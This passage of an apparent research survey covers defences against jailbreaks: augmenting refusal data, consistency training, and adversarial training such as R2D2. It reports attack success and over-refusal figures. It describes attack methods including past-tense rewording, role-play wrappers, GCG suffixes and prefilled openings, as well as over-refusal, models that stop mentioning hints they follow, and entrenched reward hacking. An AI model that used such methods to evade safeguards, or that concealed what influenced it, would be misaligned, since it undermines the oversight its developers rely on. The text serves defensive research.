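Developers have not settled on what share of the training data should be refusals. Klerings and colleagues cut safety examples from 10% of their mix to 1% to limit over-refusal. In the main WildJailbreak experiment, harmful requests made up 20% of the training data. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in reinforcement learning. The kind of harmless example probably matters more than the share of refusals. WildJailbreak's harmless examples were written to resemble harmful requests, and the model trained on WildJailbreak refused only 8.8% of XSTest's harmless requests. In the past-tense experiment, the harmless examples were all general conversations,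 and a mix with 5% refusals led to 22% over-refusal. However, the two experiments also used different models and tests.

### Does training on one kind of change protect against another?

Protection carries over to kinds of change that the training left out, but unevenly, and mostly to changes that resemble those in training. The past-tense experiment could not show this, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the fine-tuned models only on the present and past tenses. Some other tests also cover only kinds of change used in training. The training data for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a model that screens requests and answers for a chatbot, includes 38,729 examples with eight kinds of character noise, and its robustness test uses five of those eight.

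In one of the clearest tests, Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1 8B three times on a tenth of the public Tulu data, once with no safety examples, once with safety examples all phrased as commands, and once with safety examples in a mixture of grammatical forms. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) over ten attempts, in per cent.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
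|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Present-tense question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Future-tense question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |
| Past-tense question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Noun phrase in place of the verb | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |

Training on commands protected the model almost as well against statements as against commands. It stopped between a third and a half of the previously successful attacks phrased as questions, but hardly any of those phrased as conditionals. The mixed training set covered every form in the test, so its low attack success rates show the value of coverage but provide little evidence about transfer to new forms.

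With the mixture, harmful commands unexpectedly succeeded 23% of the time instead of never. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because the mixture had fewer harmful commands, while the rest of the training data still consisted largely of commands for the model to obey. A developer should therefore keep all the original requests when adding changed copies. General abilities, such as arithmetic and following instructions, barely changed, but Klerings and colleagues do not report over-refusal for these three models.

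*WildTeaming at Scale* tests whether training on plain requests carries over to jailbreaks, and vice versa, by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2 7B on 300,000 general examples and various parts of WildJailbreak. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of attacks that succeed, and the last two show the percentage of harmless requests refused. "DAN" is a separate collection of jailbreak templates that people wrote and shared.

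| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful | WildJailbreak jailbreaks | DAN jailbreaks | XSTest, harmless | Jailbreak style, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak style only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only, both styles | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |

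Training on plain examples lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks only from 71.0% to 57.5%. Training on jailbreak examples helped more with plain harmful requests, lowering their success rate from 59.1% to 20.8%. The DAN prompts are the closest to a test on unfamiliar attacks, and the full training set lowered their success rate from 66.0% to 14.0%. However, WildJailbreak's tactics come from real users' conversations, which probably included similar prompts.

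Leaving out the harmless examples raised the ASR on the DAN templates from 14.0% to 36.7%. One possible reason is that a model that sees only harmful requests in WildJailbreak's style can learn to refuse the style, which doesn't help against attacks in a different style. Harmless examples in the same style force the model to base its refusals on what the request is for.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how well a developer can defend against a new jailbreak after seeing one successful example. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they had Llama-3.1 70B write 1,000 imitations of the example, aimed at other kinds of harm. Their best method used the imitations to retrain a separate classifier that screens requests, and left the model that answers requests unchanged. The attack success rate (ASR) fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds and more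 than 15-fold on altered versions, such as requests in a different cipher. Averaged over both sets of attacks, the ASR was about 1.3% when the classifier trained with all the imitations, but 12% when it trained only on the observed examples.

Even the altered versions belonged to strategies the classifier had seen, so these results don't show protection against a wholly new strategy. Peng and colleagues also tested over-refusal only on ordinary chats, not on harmless requests that look harmful. Their approach works best if new jailbreaks resemble recent ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which also concerns detectors, found that widely reusable jailbreaks changed gradually, which supports that assumption.

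Two more recent studies withheld entire attack methods from training. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained models to recognise the basic operations that jailbreaks combine, using examples from a few attack methods at a time. Protection against unseen attacks was especially good when the examples came from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, which hide a request inside another task, such as completing code. Protection was more limited when they came from PAIR, in which a model keeps revising the request until the attack succeeds, and FlipAttack, which reverses text.

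In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), models trained on plain harmful requests alone rejected 96.4% of attacks, almost as many as the 96.6% rejected by models also trained on human-written jailbreaks and optimised strings. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. Plain examples did little against jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak results, but the training methods differ greatly, which may explain the apparent contradiction. *AttentionSwitch* learns only which attention heads to adjust and by how much. Such limited training may strengthen a refusal mechanism the model already has, and leave little room to memorise the wording of the examples. The 96.4% is an average over several kinds of attack, so the rate for some kinds may be lower.

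Kang and colleagues found a possible reason for transfer between attacks that look nothing alike. When they plotted activations for their 1,494 prompts in two dimensions, attacks from different families often lay close together. If a model processes two attacks similarly, training it to refuse one should help it refuse the other. But a two-dimensional plot can hide differences, and they did not test transfer between families directly.

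### How harmless words become refusal triggers

Fine-tuning a model to refuse a request makes refusing more likely given the whole request, including its harmless parts. In a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, for example, the harmless parts include asking for help and mentioning a video. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers when a model has learned to associate them with refusing.

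Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. To test this, one study used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. A version of Llama-3 8B that other developers had modified to refuse very little refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests before safety training. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. With λ at 0.2, which puts most of the weight on harmless examples, it still refused 71%. This fell to 45% with looser rewrites that dropped more of the original details. In a Llama-2 model, ordinary requests that the model wrongly refused also had activations closer to those of the cleaned requests than ordinary requests that it answered did.

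Grammar and style can presumably trigger refusals too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion paired hundreds of past-tense questions with refusals but measured over-refusal only on commands, so their fine-tuned models might refuse harmless questions about history at far higher rates than those reported. In the WildJailbreak experiments, the model trained only on harmful examples refused 54.4% of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on all four parts. On XSTest, the two models' refusal rates were almost the same, at 10.0% and 8.8%.

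### Pairing harmful examples with harmless near-twins

If harmless parts of a request trigger refusals, the natural remedy is to train the model to answer other requests that contain them. For the harmless part of the training data, Xue and colleagues compared 248 cleaned requests, paired with helpful answers, with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The Llama-3 model refused 56% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests when trained with the cleaned requests and 96% when trained with Alpaca. For grade-school maths problems, the refusal rates were 1% and 96%. The model trained with the cleaned requests also complied with more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, 8.0% against 1.4%. Xue and colleagues saw broadly the same pattern with reinforcement learning and with refusals placed after a compliant opening.

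The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the near-twins, because a model that refuses nearly all maths problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions is an unusually poor baseline. Over-refusal also remained far above the 10% that the Llama-3 model showed on JailbreakBench before safety training. The harmful test requests for this model were in their original wording, so the results show a better balance between refusing and helping, but not that refusals hold under perturbation.

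Training on cleaned requests that stay close to the harmful originals teaches a model to refuse a narrower range of requests. The model then refuses fewer ordinary requests but complies with more harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues used looser versions of the cleaned requests instead, refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while compliance with SORRY-Bench requests fell from 8% to about 4%.

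Other developers write closely matched requests from scratch. The source data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that screens requests, has a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, 155,769 in all. Each counterpart keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, and changes only the purpose. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) applies the idea to a model's own refusals on political subjects. It pairs requests for a factual explanation of an event or institution with requests to argue for a position on it. Adding such pairs to the training data sharply reduced wrong refusals of similar requests, while the refusal rate stayed high for requests the model was meant to refuse. Verifying the pairs brought no significant further gain.

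Harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks need helpful answers in the training data, and developers can take these from the model itself. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples four answers to each such request from WildJailbreak and keeps one that is not a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused on 17.5% of attempts, and 91% of the requests yielded a usable answer. The other 9%, which the model refused all four times, account for about half of its wrong refusals. The method drops these requests, so correcting those refusals would require answers from another model.

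The wording of the refusals in the training data also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on answers that combined a refusal with a reason. Replacing one stock refusal with 15 phrasings led the models to answer more requests that only looked harmful, and training on the reasons alone, with no refusal phrase, worked better still. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same short sentence for all 394 of their examples, which may have caused some of the over-refusal in their experiment.

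## Training the model to answer a changed prompt as it answers the plain one

Fine-tuning on perturbed requests requires a suitable refusal for each one, which developers write themselves or generate with another model. Consistency training takes the target from the model being trained. Developers pair a plain prompt with a changed copy, record how the model handles the plain prompt, and train it to handle the copy in the same way. If the model refuses a plain request for help with fraud, that refusal becomes the target for the same request wrapped in a role-play. *Position* (2026), a case for training models to agree with themselves, expresses the goal as

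f(g(x)) = f(x) for all x,

where x is the plain prompt, g is the change and f is the model's output.

Chua and colleagues developed the method in 2024 to reduce sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. A model should give the same answer to a factual question whether or not the user adds a guess. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the method to jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) and added a version that works on activations.

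### How fixed refusals go out of date

A stored set of refusals can become stale for two reasons. If developers change their rules on what to refuse and how, the old examples train the new model on outdated rules. If the examples come from a weaker model, training on them makes the new model's answers worse. Generating new answers with the current model avoids outdated rules by design, but Irpan and colleagues found mixed evidence that it also preserves the model's ability.

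In the sycophancy experiments, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on stale answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 90.3% to 66.4%. Training on its own answers left accuracy at 89.1%. In the jailbreak experiments, the stale refusals came from the previous generation of the same model family, and accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with fresh refusals. The older models may not have been outdated enough to do harm.

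### Matching the output

The output version is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Irpan and colleagues began with harmful requests from HarmBench and made several jailbreaks from each, for example by adding a role-play, adding text before or after the request, or hiding it in a long list of harmless ones. They ran the model on the plain and jailbroken versions and kept only the pairs where it refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the model refused to begin with. They then fine-tuned the model for one pass through the data, with the loss

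L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x′ is the jailbroken prompt and y is the answer that the model gave to the plain prompt x before training. This is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, and only the source of y is new.

### Matching the activations

Activation consistency training (ACT) leaves the answer out of the loss and compares what happens inside the model as it reads the two prompts. The loss is

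L = average over ℓ and t of ‖h(x′, ℓ, t) − h₀(x, ℓ, t)‖²,

where h(x′, ℓ, t) is the activation vector after layer ℓ at position t of the changed prompt, and h₀(x, ℓ, t) is the vector that the original model computes at the matching position of the plain prompt. Training adjusts only the first term. The second never changes, so developers can compute it once and store it, as in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026). Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but it has to search for harmful disturbances to them, and ACT needs no search.

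Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations could work. While Gemma 2 2B processed a question with a user's wrong guess attached, they overwrote its activations with those from the plain question. The model then avoided the wrong guess 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting the activations in a single layer achieved only 65%, so they applied the loss to every layer.

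Training on every position led to divergent behaviour, and the added words have no counterpart in the plain prompt, so the loss covers only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. These positions are the useful ones when the added text comes first, because their activations carry its influence and the model begins its answer from the last of them. Anything before the added text needs no correction, because later tokens don't affect a model's activations at earlier positions.

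Restricting ACT to the shared ending weakens it against jailbreaks that add text after the request, because the two prompts then share only the few closing tokens that the chat format puts after every prompt. ACT still reduced the success of such attacks somewhat. Misspelling, translating or changing the tense of a request can leave an equally short shared ending. BCT needs only a pair of prompts, so it suits these changes better.

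### Results on Gemini and Gemma

Irpan and colleagues tested both versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, and on four open Gemma models. They measured ASR on 1,068 jailbreaks made from ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, and on 2,040 prompts from WildguardTest, which contains human-labelled jailbreak attempts. The jailbreaks included both kinds used in training and new kinds, and the results combine the two. For over-refusal, they used 86 XSTest requests and 105 harmless WildJailbreak requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

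The paper compares ACT and BCT with DPO and with fine-tuning on an older model's refusals. DPO raised the probability of the model's answer to the plain prompt relative to its answer to the jailbreak prompt. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as percentages.

| Training | ClearHarm, ASR | WildguardTest, ASR | XSTest, answered | Harmless in jailbreak style, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
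| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Averaged over the two tests of each kind, the untrained model had an ASR of 57.5% and answered 93.8% of the harmless requests. BCT lowered these figures to 5.7% and 75.5%, and ACT lowered them to 38.1% and 88.3%. BCT stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had worked. ACT stopped about a third, with a much smaller drop in harmless requests answered. Using both losses together gave almost the same result as BCT alone.

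Training on the older model's refusals worked better than the staleness argument would suggest. The average ASR was 12.6% and the model answered 85.1% of harmless requests, so a developer worried about over-refusal could reasonably prefer this method to BCT. The trade-off was reversed on Gemma 3. Stale refusals lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's ClearHarm ASR to 6.1%, compared with 11.0% under BCT, but the model answered only 69.9% of harmless requests in jailbreak style, compared with 89.4% under BCT. For refusals, keeping up with changing rules is therefore a stronger reason to use fresh targets than any measured gain in robustness.

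ACT's benefit varied greatly between models. It cut the ClearHarm ASR from 71.3% to 13.5% on Gemma 2 27B, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% on Gemma 3 27B. BCT cut the ASR to 3.5% and 11.0%, respectively.

The over-refusal figures are the least certain. The fall on XSTest from 89.5% to 77.9% is a difference of ten requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash also served as judge. When the researchers labelled a sample of difficult answers by hand, they agreed with its verdicts on harm 91% of the time, but with its verdicts on wrongful refusal only 79% of the time.

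### Ignoring the wrapper or refusing it

After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.1% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, down from 98.1%. If it had learned to ignore wrappers, it would still have answered nearly all of them. The training data may explain the drop. Because of the filter, every target was a refusal, so learning to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak would lower the model's loss just as well as learning to ignore wrappers.

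The natural remedy for over-refusal is to put harmless requests in the same wrappers and train the model to respond with its own helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues left out such examples to compare the methods in isolation, but they expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal. The WildJailbreak experiments support this: a model trained without harmless examples refused far more harmless requests written in jailbreak style. Irpan and colleagues also chose the training settings that scored best on a combined measure of safety and helpfulness, and some other settings produced less over-refusal but smaller safety gains.

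ACT never trains the model to produce a refusal, which may be why it caused less over-refusal. After ACT, neither Gemma 3 model refused any of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches a model to recognise unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses.

### Later tests of the output version

BCT has not always worked as well. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained five open models on jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. BCT raised the ClearHarm ASR from 51% to 61% on Gemma 3 4B, lowered it from 35% to 27% on Llama 3.1 8B, and changed it by only two points on Gemma 3 27B and each of two Qwen3 models. They had less training data, because only 65 to 175 requests per model passed the filter, and they updated only a small set of added weights. These differences may explain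 the weaker results, but the results also show that BCT doesn't work reliably without tuning.

A new variant that matches attention weights did better in the same study. These weights determine how much each position draws on every earlier one, and matching them is meant to keep the wrapper from redirecting the model's attention. The variant roughly halved the attack success rate on ClearHarm for both Gemma 3 models, but raised it from 6% to 27% for Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything.

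In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested BCT against an adaptive attacker. They trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests paired with role-play jailbreaks. For each trained model, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write jailbreaks against it, allowing eight sessions of five attempts per request. They counted an answer as harmful only if its StrongREJECT score was 0.75 or more, which is stricter than usual. The table gives percentages before and after BCT.

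| Model | Fixed jailbreaks, ASR | Adaptive attacker, ASR | Maths problems solved | Prompts with all instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 31.6 → 0.0 | 95 → 16.9 | 89.2 → 87.6 | 84.3 → 45.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.8 → 4.1 | 100 → 12.0 | 80.8 → 57.4 | 84.1 → 76.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 → 0.0 | 94 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 6.8 | 74.1 → 10.2 |

Qwen3 4B resisted every fixed jailbreak, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded on one request in six. gpt-oss-20b's perfect score means little, because the model had lost most of its ability to do anything. Heavy repetition may have caused some of the damage, since Han and colleagues made five to nine passes through a small dataset, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one pass through a larger one. To avoid this damage, Han and colleagues propose training the model on its own current answers to the attacked prompt, scored by a copy that sees only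 the plain prompt. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses this method.

BCT can also be used against attacks that supply the opening of the answer. Gautam and colleagues trained two models to continue from compliant openings with the text they would have produced without those openings. After this training, compliant openings no longer raised the rate of compliance. The versions that match internal computations failed against these attacks because the plain prompt contains nothing that corresponds to the supplied opening.

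### Matching rates instead of whole answers

BCT trains a model to reproduce its whole answer to the plain prompt when a user's hint has been added to that prompt. The plain answer doesn't mention the hint, so the model may learn to stop mentioning hints while still following them. This would be a serious side effect in reasoning models, because developers read a model's written reasoning to find out what influenced it.

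Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that after BCT, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b mentioned a hint much less often when it changed their answer. Control models, trained the same way but without hints, mentioned such hints about as often as before training.

Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model shows one chosen behaviour. For each version x of a prompt, they sample N answers and compute p(x), the share that show the behaviour. Each answer y to the changed prompt x′ then earns the reward

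r = −(p(x′) − p_ref)(T(y) − p(x′)),

where p_ref is the rate on the plain prompt, and T(y) is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if not. Suppose that a model picks the hinted option 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. An answer that picks the option earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the hinted option less common until the rates match. The reward ignores the rest of the answer.

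On types of hint not used in training, rate matching reduced hint-following as much as BCT did on Llama, and more than BCT did on gpt-oss-20b. The models mostly continued to mention the hints. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 128 answers to each version of each question, or 16,384 answers in all.

Imran and colleagues tested rate matching only on sycophancy and leave jailbreaks to future work. For refusals, the chosen behaviour would be compliance, and any wording of a refusal would earn the same reward. The method doesn't need a plain prompt, because p_ref can be the lowest rate among several versions of a prompt. This could help with a request in several languages or tenses, because the model would be trained to refuse every version as reliably as the one it already refuses most.

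### When the plain answer is unsafe

Consistency training extends the model's existing behavior to changed prompts. If a model complies with a plain harmful request, that harmful answer becomes the training target for every changed copy. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests that the model refused, but the method then does nothing for the requests it answered. GPT-4o, for example, answered many of the plain requests in SORRY-Bench. Consistency training would leave those failures in place or make them worse, so ordinary refusal training has to come first.

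In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested the danger on models they had fine-tuned to have a known fault. In sycophantic models, ACT raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, though the BCT increase was not statistically significant. These models were already sycophantic on many plain prompts, so training them to respond to changed prompts in the same way reinforced the sycophancy. The models in the DeepMind experiments usually answered plain prompts well, which explains the opposite result there.

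Consistency training does not always make a model's existing faults worse. In models trained to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, ACT reduced the behaviour by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is stable across prompts and weakens erratic behaviour. Compliance with plain harmful requests could be stable or erratic, so they recommend testing a model with attacks after consistency training as well as before.

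They also found that their training affected refusals, which it did not target. The average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 training runs. Most of these runs used other kinds of consistency training, in which a model learns from selected or revised samples of its own answers, so the result is weak evidence about BCT and ACT in particular.

Behaviour that is good on a plain prompt can also be harmful when training extends it to other prompts. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The training worked, but the model's ASR on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to remain cooperative under pressure.

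### Choosing the changes and keeping relevant context

The model supplies the target answers, but people choose which prompt changes to train on, and the protection can be narrow. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching on multiple-choice questions with hints, using two small models. Every hint in training came before the question. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence, and BCT increased that influence on one of the models. Rate matching on Llama depended least on the hint's position. If jailbreaks behave the same way, developers should vary where the added text goes during training, and testers should try positions that the training left out.

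A model may also learn to disregard context that should affect its answer, such as a correct hint. Gupta and colleagues found that all four methods reduced the influence of correct hints at least as much as that of wrong ones. This happens because a model minimises each method's loss by ignoring the hint. Changing BCT's targets according to whether the hint was correct mostly made the training less effective and did not teach the model to tell correct hints from wrong ones.

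The experiments used hints rather than harmful requests, but refusals also depend on context. A stated profession or purpose can make a borderline request reasonable, and a stated intention to hurt someone can make an ordinary request dangerous. Training pairs should therefore include only additions that leave the right answer unchanged. Tests of the trained model should also include additions that change the right answer, to check that the model still responds to them.

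## Adversarial training on text and on embeddings

Adversarial training uses a search algorithm to choose which changes to a request a model should withstand, whereas data augmentation and consistency training rely on people to choose them. At each step, the algorithm looks for the change that most weakens the current model's refusals, and developers then train the model to refuse the changed request. As the model improves, the old changes stop working and the algorithm has to find new ones.

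The standard form comes from work on image classifiers by Madry and colleagues (2018):

min over θ of E[ max over δ in T(x) of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights of the model f, x is an input, y is the right output, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. T(x) is the set of permitted changes to x, such as all shifts below a certain size. The inner maximisation is the search, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is an ordinary training update, which holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

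For language models, the search usually looks for the change that makes a chosen harmful answer most probable. The change that makes a refusal least probable would be less useful to an attacker, because a model can also fail to refuse by writing nonsense. The update then makes the harmful answer less probable and a refusal more probable. The search and the update use slightly different losses, so this is no longer strictly a min-max problem, but the two steps still alternate.

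### A toy model in two dimensions

Suppose that a model represents each request as a point (x₁, x₂) and refuses when the score

s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − c

is positive, with c = 5. A harmful request at (1, 1) scores 2, so the model refuses it. A harmless request at (0, 0) scores −5 and gets an answer. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so the harmful request lies 2/5 = 0.4 from the boundary between refusing and answering. This distance is its safety margin.

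An attacker can now move the harmful request by a distance of ε = 0.5. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights, so the worst shift is −0.5 × (3, 4)/5 = (−0.3, −0.4). This moves the request to (0.7, 0.6), where its score is −0.5, and the model answers it. A shift of the same size in a random direction would succeed only about one time in five, so an attacker who searches for the worst direction is much more dangerous than one who picks a direction at random.

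Training on the shifted request moves the boundary. Suppose the loss on a harmful request is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its slope with respect to c is 0.12 for the plain request and 0.62 for the shifted one, so the shifted request pushes c down about five times as hard. If training also shifts the harmless request towards refusal, the two pushes balance at c = 3.5, where both requests lie 0.7 from the boundary. The harmful request still scores 1 after the worst shift, so the model refuses it again.

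However, training also makes the model refuse a harmless request at (0.6, 0.6), whose score rises from −0.8 to 0.7. No value of c protects both of the original requests against shifts longer than 0.7. Methods for language models usually shift only the harmful requests, so only the ordinary conversations in the retain set keep the boundary from moving too far.

### Why text makes the search expensive

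In a neural network, the gradient shows which small change to the input numbers would make the harmful answer more probable. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token strings could be placed after a request.

The best-known search for such strings is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps, then runs the model on every candidate, typically 512 per step, to find out which swap helps. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report that producing one string for a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. Jain and colleagues (2023) had earlier avoided this computation by training on a fixed set of attacks, but their results were negative.

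### R2D2: a maintained pool of suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues reduced the computation needed by continuing earlier searches instead of starting a new one at each training step. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with its own suffix (a string placed after the request). Each training step draws eight requests, improves their suffixes with five GCG steps against the current model, and then updates the model. The improved suffixes return to the pool and become the starting points the next time they are drawn. Every 50 steps, the method resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

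The training loss is

L = −log(1 − p(h | x)) − log p(r | x) + L_SFT,

where x is the request with its suffix, h is the harmful answer and r is a fixed refusal. The term in h pushes the model away from the harmful answer, and the term in r pulls it towards the refusal. L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a dataset of normal conversations.

The 500-step run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. It improved eight existing suffixes at each step. Finding eight from scratch each time, at 20 minutes per suffix, would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

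R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack it trained on. The model, built from the base version of Mistral 7B, had an average ASR of 5.9% over three versions of GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. Across all attacks in the comparison, R2D2 ranked third among 33 models. It resisted every attack better than Zephyr 7B, a chat model from the same base with little safety training. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with graded answers, R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10, and Mistral's own chat model scored 6.5.

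### R2D2 against other changes of wording

R2D2's protection against meaningless suffixes did not extend to a change of tense. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion put harmful requests in the past tense, the attack success rate (ASR) against R2D2 rose from 23% to 98% over 20 attempts, the highest of any model they tested. The future tense gave 94%. With the stricter Llama-3 70B as judge, the rate was 21% for the plain requests, 56% for the past tense and 65% for the future tense. They did not test Zephyr without R2D2, so adversarial training may still have helped a little.

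The grammatical form of a request also affected whether R2D2 refused it. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, such as a request to explain photosynthesis. Nearly all the harmful requests in its training data are commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. Some harmful requests also succeeded when phrased politely, though the attack success rate on polite requests was only 12.5%.

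Standard benchmarks miss this kind of over-refusal because testers usually run MMLU without the markers that open a user's turn in a chat, and a model may refuse only when those markers are present. With the markers, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while Zephyr refused none.

In the most revealing test, Vega and colleagues appended random strings of various lengths to the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, using 25 strings per request, and to 80 harmless questions from MT-Bench. R2D2's training suffixes had 20 tokens, which is roughly 25 random characters. The table gives R2D2's results in per cent.

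| Characters added | Harmful requests broken at least once in 25 | Answers that comply, harmful | Answers that comply, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.5 | 33.0 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 16.3 | 68.7 |
| 15 | 41.8 | 9.2 | 56.4 |
| 25 | 25.5 | 4.6 | 44.7 |
| 50 | 19.8 | 3.2 | 41.2 |

Attacks succeeded against Zephyr without R2D2 on about 95% of the harmful requests at every string length. R2D2's protection was therefore strong at its training length and above, and it weakened steadily as the strings got shorter. Image classifiers usually show the reverse pattern, with protection only against changes weaker than those in training.

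A learned shortcut would explain this. In R2D2's training, every request with a meaningless suffix was paired with a refusal, and the ordinary conversations never had such a suffix. The model could lower its loss by learning to refuse any prompt containing gibberish, whatever the request was. A longer string is easier to recognise as gibberish, so it triggers more refusals of both harmless and harmful questions. Many refusals of harmless questions repeated the exact refusal sentence used in training.

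Another result from Vega and colleagues also suggests that R2D2 refuses partly because it recognises random strings, not only because of what the request asks for. R2D2 complied with 62% of the SORRY-Bench requests when they had no string attached, but only 4.6% of its answers complied when 25 random characters followed the request. Random deletions, which leave no string to recognise, still succeeded on 86% of the requests, compared with 96% for Zephyr. The content of the request still matters, because R2D2 refused harmful requests with suffixes far more often than harmless ones with suffixes. Vega and colleagues suggest adding harmless requests with random strings to the training data, much as WildJailbreak includes harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks.

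### Shifting embeddings instead of tokens

Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attack change the embeddings directly, by adding a small vector δ to the embedding of every token in the request. Embeddings, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts, so the search can follow the gradient:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(h | E(x) + δ)),

where E(x) is the sequence of embeddings, h is the harmful answer and α is the step size. The shift at each token may be no longer than ε, which the researchers set relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, at 5% for Mistral 7B and 7.5% for Zephyr 7B. Ten such steps complete an attack. Each step runs the model once forwards and once backwards, with no list of candidates to test.

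The model then trains on the shifted request with the loss

L = −½ log p(r | E(x) + δ) + ½ log p(h | E(x) + δ) − log p(y | u),

where r is again a fixed refusal and u is an ordinary request with its answer y. These terms pull the model towards refusal, push it away from harm and retain its normal behaviour. Ordinary examples outnumber harmful ones by seven to one.

R2D2's away term is −log(1 − p), whose slope fades once the harmful answer is improbable. Xhonneux and colleagues instead use log p, which can fall without limit, so training could keep lowering it at the expense of everything else. To prevent this, they almost switch off the toward and away terms once each passes a set value. They got a considerably worse balance between safety and usefulness with R2D2's away term.

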